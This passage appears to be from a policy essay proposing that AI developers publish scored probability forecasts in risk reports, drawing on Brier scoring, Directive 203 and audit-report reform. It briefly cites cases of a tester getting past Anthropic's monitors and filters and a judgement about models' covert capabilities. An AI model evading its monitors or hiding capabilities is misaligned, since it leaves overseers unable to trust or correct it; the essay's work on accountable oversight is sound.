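Anthropic's record suggests that such claims would be real tests. A METR researcher got past its monitors, a later search found another break-in, and some conversations went through without the filters. If Anthropic had published probabilities for these events beforehand, readers would now have some evidence of whether to trust it when it calls a risk "unlikely".

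The Brier score, a common way to mark forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a developer believes there is a 30% chance that a tester will beat its monitors. If it publishes 30%, its expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. If it publishes a more reassuring 10%, its expected score is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 0.25. A developer that cares about its score therefore does best by publishing what it believes.

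A few dozen claims would be enough to detect a large slant. Suppose a developer assigns a 10% probability to each of 50 independent events whose true probability is 30%. About 15 will happen, although the forecasts imply about five. If the forecasts were right, the chance of 15 or more would be below 1 in 1,000.

The developer shouldn't choose all the claims, or it will pick easy ones. It shouldn't judge the outcomes either, since it could avoid an embarrassing result by searching less carefully. Even a developer with an excellent score could be badly wrong about catastrophe, because skill at predicting how monitors will perform next month may not extend to events nobody has seen. Readers would learn more from a bad score, because if a company is overconfident about its own filters, they have little reason to accept its confidence about much harder questions.

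Directive 203 already contains similar guidance. Analysts should name indicators that would change their judgments and write clearly enough for others to assess their accuracy. They also "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong".

### How audit opinions became boilerplate

Accountants have used standard wording for much longer. When a US auditor finds no serious problem, the auditor writes that the company's accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" its financial position. The form of the auditor's report barely changed between the 1940s and 2017.

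The uniformity is useful because readers notice any departure from it. If an auditor reports "substantial doubt" that a company can stay in business for another year, lenders take note. But most listed companies receive the clean opinion, so investors learn very little from it about how those companies differ. Arthur Andersen gave Enron a clean opinion on its accounts for 2000, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

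Safety engineers call a similar failure "paper safety". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the term for safety cases that become bureaucratic exercises and simply approve what a company has already decided. AI risk reports could become the same kind of exercise. Anthropic used "very low but not negligible" in two successive reports on misalignment. If every developer adopted an official phrase for acceptable risk, most reports would soon contain it. Under Directive 203, analysts are supposed to avoid boilerplate and explain what has changed since their last judgment. Anthropic did some of this in April 2026, when it added "but higher than for previous models".

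Audit regulators kept the standard sentence and required auditors to add more specific information. From 2013, auditors of large UK-listed companies had to describe the risks of misstatement that had most affected their work. A similar US rule, adopted in 2017, requires auditors to identify "critical audit matters", which involve especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement, and explain how they dealt with them.

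Studies of the UK reform have had mixed results. In 2018, Gutierrez and colleagues found no reliable effect on investors' reactions, audit fees or audit quality. In 2019, Reid and colleagues found better financial reporting without significantly higher costs. Lennox and colleagues later suggested that investors reacted weakly because they already knew about most of the risks from other sources, such as the companies' own announcements.

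Readers of AI risk reports have far fewer other sources, so they might learn more from a similar requirement. It would resemble METR's 2025 request that Anthropic identify the evidence its conclusion most depended on. A developer could print one standard sentence, with its range in brackets, and then explain in its own words which judgement had been hardest and what the rating would have been if that judgement were wrong. In Anthropic's August report, the obvious candidate for the hardest judgement was the claim that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
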